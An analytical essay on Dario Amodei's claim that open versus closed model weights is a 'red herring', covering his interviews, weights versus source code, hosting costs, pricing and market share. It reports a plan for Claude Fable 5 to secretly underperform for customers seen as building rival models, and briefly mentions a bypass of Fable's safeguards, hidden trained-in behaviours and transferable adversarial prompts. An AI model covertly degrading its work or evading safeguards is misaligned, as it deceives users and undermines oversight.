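# Dario Amodei's claim that open versus closed weights is a red herring

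## What Amodei said in 2025, and what he was answering

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In several interviews in 2025, he argued that whether a company publishes its model's weights makes little difference to competition between AI companies. He called the question a "red herring" because he thinks what counts is how good the model is.

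Training a model sets its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what it does. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though its maker may keep the training data and code private. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Running a finished model to produce output is called inference, and a company that runs a model on its own or rented chips and sells the output is called a host. Customers' software sends requests to the host through an API, an interface for programs. People in the industry often say "open source" when they mean open weights, and Amodei does too, even while objecting to the term.

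### DeepSeek-R1 and the January essay

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights, along with smaller versions that could run on a good laptop, which it had made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Lawfare reported that the full model cost 27 times less to use than o1, OpenAI's comparable model, and that by 26 January DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's download chart, ahead of ChatGPT. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) put the price gap between R1 and its peers at forty times. On Monday 27 January shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%.

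A Chinese company had come close to the quality of American models at a low price, and it was also giving its model away. In most of what he said over the following months, Amodei tried to treat these as separate issues.

Amodei's first public response, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, dealt only with the first of them. He argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what the trend predicted. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3, the DeepSeek model underneath R1, was by his generous estimate about a factor of two behind the leading American models of the year before. Together, these two factors meant that a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would be "totally normal". DeepSeek's own figure for V3 was $6 million, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so he judged DeepSeek to be on trend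 at best. R1 interested him less than V3 because it added a second stage of training that OpenAI had already shown to work. He did see something new in a Chinese company being the first to reach this point on the cost curve, and he concluded that American controls on chip exports mattered more than before.

Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* does not mention DeepSeek's open weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed this out the same day in a note with the same title. The open weights were "Not mentioned once, even in passing", he wrote, although open release was what set DeepSeek apart from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Another early reply, Hugging Face's *Why we (don't) need export control*, also faulted the essay for missing points about open source.

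The omission is partly understandable. Amodei had said at the start that he would not address whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his, and a shortage of chips limits a developer whether or not it publishes its weights. But in a footnote he explained the attention R1 had drawn by noting that users could see its reasoning, which o1 did not allow. He apparently did not consider that R1 might have drawn attention because anyone could download it.

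He had also been making the business case in private while Anthropic was raising $3.5 billion in a round led by the venture firm Lightspeed. According to Big Technology, as the DeepSeek story spread, Amodei told the firm's partners that someone still has to set up a downloaded model on a cloud service and run it, which takes skill and money. Lightspeed wired $1 billion on the Monday of the crash. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it served early on to reassure investors, and Amodei had a large stake in whether it was right.

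### "Mostly — not entirely, but mostly"

A week after the essay, Jordan Schneider, host of the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei what he made of DeepSeek's open release. The interview was published on 5 February 2025. Amodei replied that the release had several properties, including the published weights and the fact that a Chinese company had produced a strong, efficient model. He called the strong model much more important. He said his essay would have read "almost entirely the same, maybe entirely the same" if DeepSeek had only offered the model through an API.

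He then said that Anthropic's main competitors were the people who released strong models, with open weights or without, and that a model's strength accounted for "about 80 to 90%" of how much it had mattered as a rival. He cited no data for this, and it is best read as a chief executive's impression of his own market. If the figure is right, the remaining 10 to 20% covers everything else about a rival, including openness and presumably price.

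To support the figure, he said Anthropic had seen no evidence in the marketplace that people chose models for their open weights, separately from how the models behaved, though he allowed "a little bit of a convenience factor". He also expected many open releases to end, because companies that start by giving weights away eventually need to make a profit and then often stop.

Schneider pressed Amodei on the margin Anthropic takes on every API call, implying that a customer with the weights could avoid it. Amodei answered that any model has to run on a cloud, which also involves a margin. He thought differences in how efficiently companies run their models matter far more than the rest, and said that in some weeks Anthropic had made inference about 20% more efficient. If a Chinese company got very good at serving its model cheaply, the two sides would compete over that. He concluded that whether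 the weights are available is "mostly — not entirely, but mostly — a red herring".

Amodei used the phrase at the end of an answer about margins and running costs. He was making a hedged business claim, and he did not say what the hedge was for, apart from convenience.

Schneider's next question was about security, and here Amodei made a separate claim in rather similar words. When would governments start to worry about open releases? From a security perspective too, Amodei said, the difference between open and closed was "for some intents and purposes, overblown", because the most important thing is how powerful a model is. He did not want China to get a very powerful model by theft, and he did not want China to get it by release. A weak model did not concern him either way. (Earlier in the conversation he had recalled telling the Senate in 2023 that open-weight models were fine up to a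 certain scale.)

The difference between the two claims matters most for the most powerful models. A strong rival model is bad news for a competitor whether it is open or closed. But for someone worried about who gets hold of a dangerous model, keeping the weights private matters more as the model gets stronger, since publishing them has the same result as theft. A reader could accept everything Amodei said about competition and still want the most powerful models closed, and his own answer points toward that view.

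Later in the interview, Schneider asked whether open-source AI might be a democratizing force, and Amodei doubted that too. He said that even if a citizen of an autocracy had the model weights on a flash drive, the state would still have the biggest clusters of chips and the greatest ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further for its own purposes. He compared this to having TikTok's code, which would not change the network's effect on people because that effect comes from operating at scale.

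### "It's not free"

By the summer, the question had become whether Anthropic could survive. Most of its revenue came through the API, from businesses that built Claude into their own products. Big Technology pointed out that a company without an app people open out of habit, like ChatGPT, has to have the leading model or risk losing customers to whoever does.

On the Big Technology Podcast of 30 July 2025, Amodei explained to Alex Kantrowitz how a company can lose money every year while each of its models makes a profit (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $100 million to train brings in $200 million the next year, but the company spends $1 billion that same year on the successor. He said that a company that stopped paying for successors would probably have a viable business with its existing models. Kantrowitz asked whether customers could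 replace Anthropic's models with open-source ones if Anthropic did stop and open source caught up.

Amodei began with investors, who he said still think in terms from the last generation of technology, such as moats, commoditization, and open source as something that undermines a business. He had never thought in those terms and believed he predicted better as a result. People can see the source code of open-source software, he said, but with a model they get weights, and "we can't see inside the model". So the benefits of many people working on the same thing and adding to each other's work do not carry over in quite the same way.

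He had therefore always seen openness as a red herring, and called open versus closed "the wrong axis". When a new model comes out, he asks whether it is good and whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter. He did not think it mattered that DeepSeek was open, because someone still has to host the model on a cloud, and big models are hard to run. Anthropic and others were also beginning to offer on their clouds much of what people can do with open weights. Customers could fine-tune a closed model there, and Anthropic was looking at ways to let them examine a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works.

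"But if it's free and cheap to run—" Kantrowitz began. "It's not free," Amodei said, because someone has to run the inference and make it fast. The conversation then moved on to Amodei's childhood in San Francisco.

Amodei's reply left two of Kantrowitz's points unanswered. Kantrowitz had said free *and cheap*, but Amodei addressed only free. Kantrowitz had also supposed that an open model had caught up with Anthropic's. Amodei's reply that he looks only at quality doesn't answer that case, and if anything it concedes that such a model would be a serious competitor. Amodei also dropped his hedge from February, now saying that it "actually doesn't matter either way".

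Some press reports made the claim even stronger. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2025), reported that he argued there can be "no such thing as open-source development" of AI as it now stands, because language models are opaque. Amodei said only that open source works differently in AI and that some of its benefits carry over poorly, which does not rule out people building on published weights. A note under the Fortune article says that generative AI was used for the first draft and that an editor checked it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* kept the qualification "in the same way" and is safer to rely on.

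Fortune also printed a statement from Nvidia opposing "regulatory capture against open source" right after its paraphrase of Amodei, which makes the statement read like a rebuttal. But Nvidia had already given Big Technology the same line for a profile published the day before the podcast. In that profile, the line was part of a quarrel over regulation and export controls.

### Later versions, and the argument laid out

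In August 2025 Amodei discussed the subject again on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe co-founder John Collison. Collison raised relational databases as a precedent, since the first successful ones were proprietary and open source then caught up. Amodei's reply was more careful than the one he had given Kantrowitz. He said the analogy to earlier technology is "only partial" and the industry is still finding out what an open-weight model is. He said nobody can read the weights the way they read code, and research into the insides of models is not "anywhere close" to changing that. He treated it as an open question whether the weights are worth much more than a "thick API" that lets customers fine-tune. He also noted that someone has to pay for hosting, "and then you're back to the margin or some portion of the margin".

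In an interview of 24 February 2026, which The Singju Post also transcribed, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath asked whether someone building an application should pick open source every time. Amodei said that many of the Chinese models were tuned to do well on public tests and had done a lot worse on one that its makers had kept private. More broadly, he compared choosing a model to choosing between the best programmer in the world and the 10,000th best. Both are very skilled, he said, but employers still care enormously about the difference. For the most capable model, he argued, price "within a range" does not matter much, and neither does "the format in which it's presented". This is the red herring claim without the phrase, but it is narrower because it concerns the best model and the people who need it, and has little bearing on buyers for whom a less capable model would be good enough.

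Put together from these interviews, the argument runs:

1. People cannot read a model's weights, or improve them jointly, in the way they read and improve source code.
2. Someone has to host any large model, and hosting costs money.
3. The hosts of closed models increasingly offer what people want weights for, such as fine-tuning.
4. Customers choose a model by its quality at their tasks.
5. Therefore whether a model is open or closed is the wrong thing to look at when judging how serious a competitor it is.

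Amodei's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If customers buy the best model for the job and hardly consider anything else, it would not much matter to Anthropic if weights were perfectly readable and hosting cost next to nothing. The first three premises become important when two models are about equally good, which was the case Kantrowitz described.

In that case the argument looks weaker. Hosting costs money, but that does not show that it costs as much as Anthropic charges. Amodei's own wording allows for a difference. He spoke to Collison of "some portion of the margin", and wrote in a July 2026 position paper for Anthropic that harmless open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". The threat from an equally good open model would depend on the size of that portion of the margin. The third premise describes a trend. In mid-2025 Anthropic was still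 only "looking at" ways to give customers access to a model's activations, while a customer who downloads the weights does not have to wait for the host to decide.

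## How published weights differ from open-source code

Suppose a program gets leap years wrong. A programmer who has the source code can find the function that handles dates, correct the faulty line and send the fix to the program's maintainers. The maintainers can read the change in a minute, test it and merge it into the official version, and everyone who updates gets the fix. *Git-Theta* (2023), which introduced a tool meant to bring this way of working to AI models, notes that scattered communities have built operating systems, compilers and web servers from huge numbers of such contributions.

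If a language model gets leap years wrong, there is usually no single faulty number to find among its billions of weights, because many weights together produce each behaviour and also contribute to others. Someone can train the model further on correct examples, but that may change weights throughout the file. Neither they nor the model's maker can tell from the new weights how else the model's behaviour has changed, so they have to run the model and test it. If a second person has repaired something else, combining the two repairs is a research problem, whereas combining two fixes to code is routine.

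So Amodei was right that people can't read and patch weights as they do code. It doesn't follow that publishing them achieves little.

### What a release of weights leaves out

Weights are closer to a finished program than to source code. Developers write and edit the training code and the dataset, and training turns these into weights, much as a compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run.

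In its 2024 *Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts weights as open source only if they come with the code and "data information" that went into making them. According to InfoQ (2024), this information must cover where the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and processed it, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If a developer publishes only the weights, people cannot check whether the training data was full of wrong dates, or remove those dates and retrain the model, though few could afford the retraining anyway.

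Most of what people download now falls short of that standard. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. For the most popular models, which make up about half of all downloads, they recorded whether the training data was available. The share of downloads going to models with available data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, so the comparison with open-source software was getting weaker at the time Amodei was rejecting it.

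### What people can do with weights they cannot read

People who have the weights can still change a model in several ways. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists three besides fine-tuning. An adapter is a small trainable module added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning all the weights. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, without further training.

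Researchers can also record a model's activations as it runs, or alter them and observe the effects. According to the essay *Open Weight Durability* (2026), open models were at first mostly useful for this kind of research, because they let small groups experiment with training and interpretability. Anyone can keep a copy of the weights and continue running that exact version.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on several thousand old letters and runs it on its own servers, so the patient records stay in the building. The hospital can test one version thoroughly and use it for years, and it can quantize the model to fit cheaper chips. If the letters contain odd errors, its engineers can examine the model's activations.

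In return, the hospital has to find the engineers, pay for the machines and maintain the safeguards itself. When the model's maker publishes a better version, the hospital has to redo its fine-tuning to use it. It also takes on the weaknesses of the original model, which anyone can download and use to practise attacks. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, transfer better to a fine-tuned model when attackers developed them on its parent than on an unrelated model.

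With a closed host, the hospital uploads the letters, the host does the training, and the hospital can then use a private version of the host's model. The hospital needs no chips of its own and much less expertise, and it may start from a better model. But the letters go to another company, under whatever terms the contract sets. The hospital can't take the tuned weights or examine the activations, and its model works only as long as the host keeps the underlying model running.

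### What closed hosts offered by late 2026

The hospital might also struggle to find a closed host for this. Amodei said in 2025 that hosts were starting to offer much of what people wanted weights for, but OpenAI has since been withdrawing fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, so a hospital starting in December 2026 would be too late. On 2 July it also excluded organizations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

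Anthropic has offered fine-tuning through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but for its small models. When the service opened to everyone in November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described it as the only fully managed way to fine-tune any Claude model. Claude 3 Haiku was the most compact of those models, and AWS still listed it in 2026. Anthropic's sample code names the newer Haiku 4.5, so customers may be able to fine-tune that model too, but it isn't Anthropic's best model either.

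Meanwhile, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced hosted training for open-weight models from Alibaba (the Qwen family), DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b). The hospital could use this service without managing any machines. It would still have to send its letters to a host, but if AWS dropped the service, it could download the same base model and repeat the training elsewhere.

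Amodei's claim is harder to judge for activations, because he had said only that Anthropic was looking at ways to offer access to them. None of the large closed hosts seems to have since offered a general service for this. Customers of the fine-tuning services send in examples and get back a model they can query, but they cannot inspect its internals. On this evidence, Amodei was expressing a hope about closed hosts more than describing a trend.

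### Whether the work adds up

Amodei also argued that the benefits of many people building on each other's work don't carry over well to models. Hugging Face's records allow a rough test of this, because people who upload a model can name the one they started from.

Many models start from someone else's weights. Wei and colleagues collected the records of 2,556,240 models in February 2026 and found usable family links for 750,495, about 29%. After cleaning the data, they counted 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters and 124,908 quantized models, but only 14,455 merges. The true number of descendants is probably higher because, as *modelDNA* (2026) points out, naming the parent is optional, nobody verifies it and many people leave it out.

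Most of these lineages are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models. Among fine-tuned models, it counts 191,072 links from parent to child but only 40,922 chains of three. Each fine-tuned model in its trees has one parent, so about a fifth of them descend from another fine-tuned model. About 6% have at least three ancestors, and a few family lines are nearly 40 generations deep. In the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, 18 models descend directly from the original, and 13 of those are quantized copies. Two of the 18 have descendants of their own.

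Wei and colleagues also asked what happens after somebody publishes a modified model. For each of 29,286 models with both a parent and offspring, they looked at the models that appeared over the next 90 days. They counted those that built on the modified model but not its parent (X), those that built on the parent but not the modified model (Z), and those that built on both (Y). The score is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

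and runs from −1, where everyone goes on using the parent, to 1, where everyone switches. The average was −0.53, and the commonest scores lay near −1.

This seems to be evidence against the idea that improvements accumulate, though the measure is harsh. A popular parent may have thousands of children, so even an excellent child will score close to −1 unless it has many children of its own. The typical score turned positive only at around 149 direct descendants. Still, a programmer who starts from the official version of a program gets everyone's merged fixes, while a developer who starts from a model's original weights gets none of the later improvements.

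Family trees of this kind can't show whether improvements return to the original model, because every link runs from parent to child. A company may well learn from what outsiders did with one model and use the lessons in the next, but the records often don't connect the two, as Wei and colleagues note of Qwen2 and Qwen3. The available evidence about behaviour on the site suggests that little comes back directly. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that people gathered around a new model and soon moved on to a newer one. They tended to ask for documentation, support or wider access, and seldom contributed improvements to the model itself.

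Some projects are exceptions, because people collaborate on them before the weights exist. More than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations worked on the BLOOM model, according to Linåker and colleagues. Marin, a newer project, develops its models the way software is developed, with proposed changes and public code review. These contributors can build on each other's work because they share the code, data and decisions that go into training. These make up much of what the Open Source Initiative asks for, and a release of weights alone omits them.

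Developers can also build on models without having their weights. *Model Maps* (2026) traced what went into a set of large models, up to nine steps back, and found that most of them, including open-weight models, depended significantly on closed ones. Much of this dependence presumably comes from training data that closed models wrote or filtered. This helps Amodei's case because some of the sharing happens whether or not anyone publishes weights.

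The strongest evidence against Amodei on this point is how widely people use repackaged models. Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Repackaging doesn't make the original model more capable, but it makes the model usable for people its maker never served, without needing the maker's permission.

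### Control without readability

Defenders of open weights can concede nearly all of this. Their best reply is that they want weights for control, which doesn't require being able to read them.

The security engineer Niels Provos argued on 14 June 2026, in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, that a company that builds a closed model into its product depends on a service that can change while the company's own code stays the same. The host sets the price, decides what the model will refuse to do and can retire it. With downloaded weights, the company can keep the exact version it tested. Provos thinks open weights are cheaper too, but calls that "the least of it". He adds that using a Chinese developer's API would only replace one supplier with another, because the independence comes from holding the weights.

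Provos's main example was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June. Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that it would make Fable less effective for customers who appeared to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic switched within days to visibly handing over to another model. Provos compared the original plan to a compiler that detects that a customer is building a rival compiler and quietly produces a worse program.

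He goes too far when he calls open weights "auditable". A developer could train a hidden behaviour into a model before publishing it, and the buyer can't find it by reading the weights. The buyer does get a model that stays the same between tests and all the reasoning text it produces, which closed hosts often shorten or withhold. The buyer can check less than an audit of source code would allow, but more than a customer of a closed model can.

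A much bigger example came two days before Provos published, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order on 12 June. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall, but it switched both models off for all customers worldwide because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* explains, enforcing a nationality rule across a shared cloud service was impractical. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access was restored the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

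If customers had been running Fable 5 from downloaded weights, neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off their copies in this way. The same fact worries people who think some models are too dangerous to release. A government can still forbid people to use a model or order a cloud company to stop running it. But it would have to pursue users and hosts separately, and a hospital with its own servers would have had time to plan.

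Anthropic's other models also stayed available during the shutdown, so most customers had something to fall back on. Provos himself says only that the gap between open models and the best closed ones is narrowing, so a customer who had chosen an open model to avoid the interruption would probably have been using a weaker one the whole time. For many businesses, having the best model for the rest of the year may be worth 19 days without it, though a hospital whose letters stop might disagree.

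In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the same month, the AI researcher Andrew Ng focused less on the outage than on what it taught customers about their suppliers. He also objected to Anthropic's new rule that it would keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, which would matter a good deal to anyone handling patient records. Developers, he wrote, were now wondering whether they could safely build on any one closed provider. They had some reason to worry about providers other than Anthropic, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Ng said the events were speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". He gave no figures for how many were acting on this, or how much quality they would give up for it.

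## Running costs, model quality and competition

An organization that wants a model nobody else can switch off has to find chips to run it on. Amodei was referring to this expense when he told Kantrowitz that an open model is "not free", and it is substantial for models that compete with Claude.

### The cost of running a large model

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, and they all have to fit in the chips' own memory for the model to run fast. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, so R1 doesn't fit. A server with eight 141 GB chips has 1,128 GB, which leaves room for the text the model is processing.

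Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is much larger. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. That comes to 1,400 GB, too much even for the server with 1,128 GB. The true figure is somewhat higher because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per weight, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Two such servers would hold the model, but in its launch statement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more chips for efficiency.

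R1 and K3 are both mixtures of experts. Most of their weights belong to separate groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few groups for each token (a word or part of a word). K3 has 896 experts and picks 16 of them per token. The next token may need different ones, so the server has to keep all of them in memory. Memory use therefore depends on the total number of weights, while computation depends on the number used for each token, called active weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 has 37 billion active weights. K3 has 104 billion. K3 has about 4.2 times as many weights as R1 in total but needs only about 2.8 times as much computation per token.

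A lone user of K3 pays for chips that hold 2.8 trillion weights and uses less than 4% of the weights for any one token. A host with thousands of customers can process many requests together and spread the same expense over all of them. The cost of a token works out as:

dollars per million tokens = hourly server price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

Suppose a server rents for $24 an hour. If it produces 5,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $1.33. If demand is low and it averages 250 a second, a million tokens cost $26.67, because the rent stays the same. A hospital that writes discharge letters for a few hours a day would be closer to the higher figure. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 at launch. To match that price, even without counting engineers' pay, the $24 server would have to average about 3,000 tokens a second, day and night.

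### Competition among hosts

Amodei is right that running a large model yourself is expensive, especially if you don't use it much. But customers can benefit from open weights without having their own server, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the model. Anthropic decides who may sell Claude, so it can charge well above running costs for as long as customers have no good alternative. A host that tried this with an open model could lose its customers to another host selling the same model.

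Something like this happened with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. In June 2026, *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, a page on the small price-tracking site Token Monopoly, listed 22 hosts for the model. For 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month, Moonshot charged $263. Eleven hosts charged less. The cheapest charged $204 and the most expensive $315.

Hosts have competed much less on the price of K3. DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026) reproduces prices from 17 November for eight outside hosts, and seven of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepInfra sells K3 too, at 5% less, and wrote the comparison to win customers. It isn't clear why the prices are so similar. K3 is costly to run, and Moonshot published it under its own licence, which may affect what hosts charge. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The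 Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and a host that can sell everything it produces has little reason to cut prices.

These hosts still give customers some choice. For the same price, Nebius produces about 228 tokens a second for a single request, compared with 47 at Moonshot. Another host, Doubleword, halves the price for customers who can wait up to 24 hours, presumably because it can run their requests when its chips would otherwise be idle.

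Even at Moonshot's own price, K3 was cheaper than the closed models closest to it in quality. The table combines July 2026 prices from Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank and has no model to sell, with scores that codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The scores are from the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The last column gives the cost of running the whole index, which accounts for some models using far more tokens to reach an answer.

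| Model | Weights | Index score | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 59.9 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 58.9 | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 57.1 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 55.7 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 51.1 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |

K3 cost 35% less to test than Opus 4.8 and scored slightly higher, but it was the slowest of the models Taboga compared. Some closed models are cheap. xAI's Grok 4.5, which is a little weaker than K3, cost $640 to test, less than the open GLM-5.2.

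The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also got mixed results when it compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. So open weights often lower the price of a given level of quality, but buyers who assume open models are always cheaper would miss some good closed ones.

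### If DeepSeek had sold R1 only through an API

Amodei told ChinaTalk that his essay on DeepSeek might well have read the same if the company had offered R1 only through an API. But customers would then have had to send every request to DeepSeek, no American company could have hosted R1 on American servers, and DeepSeek alone would have set the price. Taboga points out that because the weights were public, the cost of renting chips limited the price.

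Open weights matter to buyers who like a model but don't trust the company that made it. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A buyer who runs the weights on trusted servers can keep its data away from DeepSeek, though the model may still have hidden flaws.

The US government's CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud chips so that it could use its unpublished tests without sending them to DeepSeek. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

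It is unclear how much business R1 gained from being open. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and AI industries, that "No one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely too strong, but American companies were free to host R1, and if the claim is roughly right, they found few customers who could make money with it. In that case the model's quality held it back, as Amodei would expect.

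### How far quality decides

The best models have been closed, but their lead over open models is short and its size depends on the tests. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, measures the lead with an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lead of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lead was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tests, Epoch put the lead at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

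CAISI estimated a longer gap in May 2026, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The gap appeared to be about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in a small gap. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that is competing with China. CAISI's result deserves more weight here because it picked its tests before seeing the scores and included some that outside developers could not have trained for. The result also fits Amodei's statement to Kamath that Chinese models do worse on private tests.

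The launch of K3 widened the disagreement. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the gap was now closer to weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months and, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four. The two government institutes found K3 well behind on hacking. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

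In 2025, open models were a few months behind closed ones and cost much less, but they didn't win a large share of the market, which suggests that customers consider more than quality and price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can send requests to many hosts. Closed models handled 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the revenue, at about six times the price of open ones. Many customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an available open one. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to open models would have saved customers about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

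Some caution is warranted because Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market, and customers may have noticed differences in quality that the tests missed. Still, the result counts against Amodei's claim that quality decides, even though it supports his view that customers don't seek out open weights. Nagle and Yue suggest that habit, brand trust, switching costs or lack of information may explain the customers' choices.

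Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have since fallen from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic nearly tripled in those six months, but traffic to all other models grew more than fifteenfold. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported a similar result in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, which put the open share at 69.1%.

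The capability gap hardly moved over this period, so a shrinking lead can't explain the change. It may have happened because open models became good enough for more kinds of work. Cloutier and colleagues think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Once a model can do the job, a customer has less reason to pay more for a better one. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

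However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and token counts don't measure revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would receive about 64% of the spending with 23% of the tokens. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion in August 2026. Cheap open models now do a lot of work that Anthropic's models might have done, but Anthropic has still grown very fast.

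### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of front-end web coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Moonshot said K3 still trailed those two models overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

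Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity. This strongly supports Amodei's argument, since Moonshot had an excellent model and customers who wanted to pay for it, but couldn't serve them.

But then Moonshot published the weights, which let other companies sell K3 using their own chips. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 hosts, including Moonshot, Amazon and Databricks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had predicted this in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, saying that an open release lets a developer draw on "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". If K3 had been closed, Moonshot could still have made deals with cloud companies, as Anthropic does, but it would have had to negotiate each deal and trust each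 company with its weights.

A rival's shortage of chips protects Anthropic less when the rival's model is open, because other companies can run the model. When Amazon sells Moonshot's K3, Anthropic can lose customers even if Moonshot earns little from the sales.

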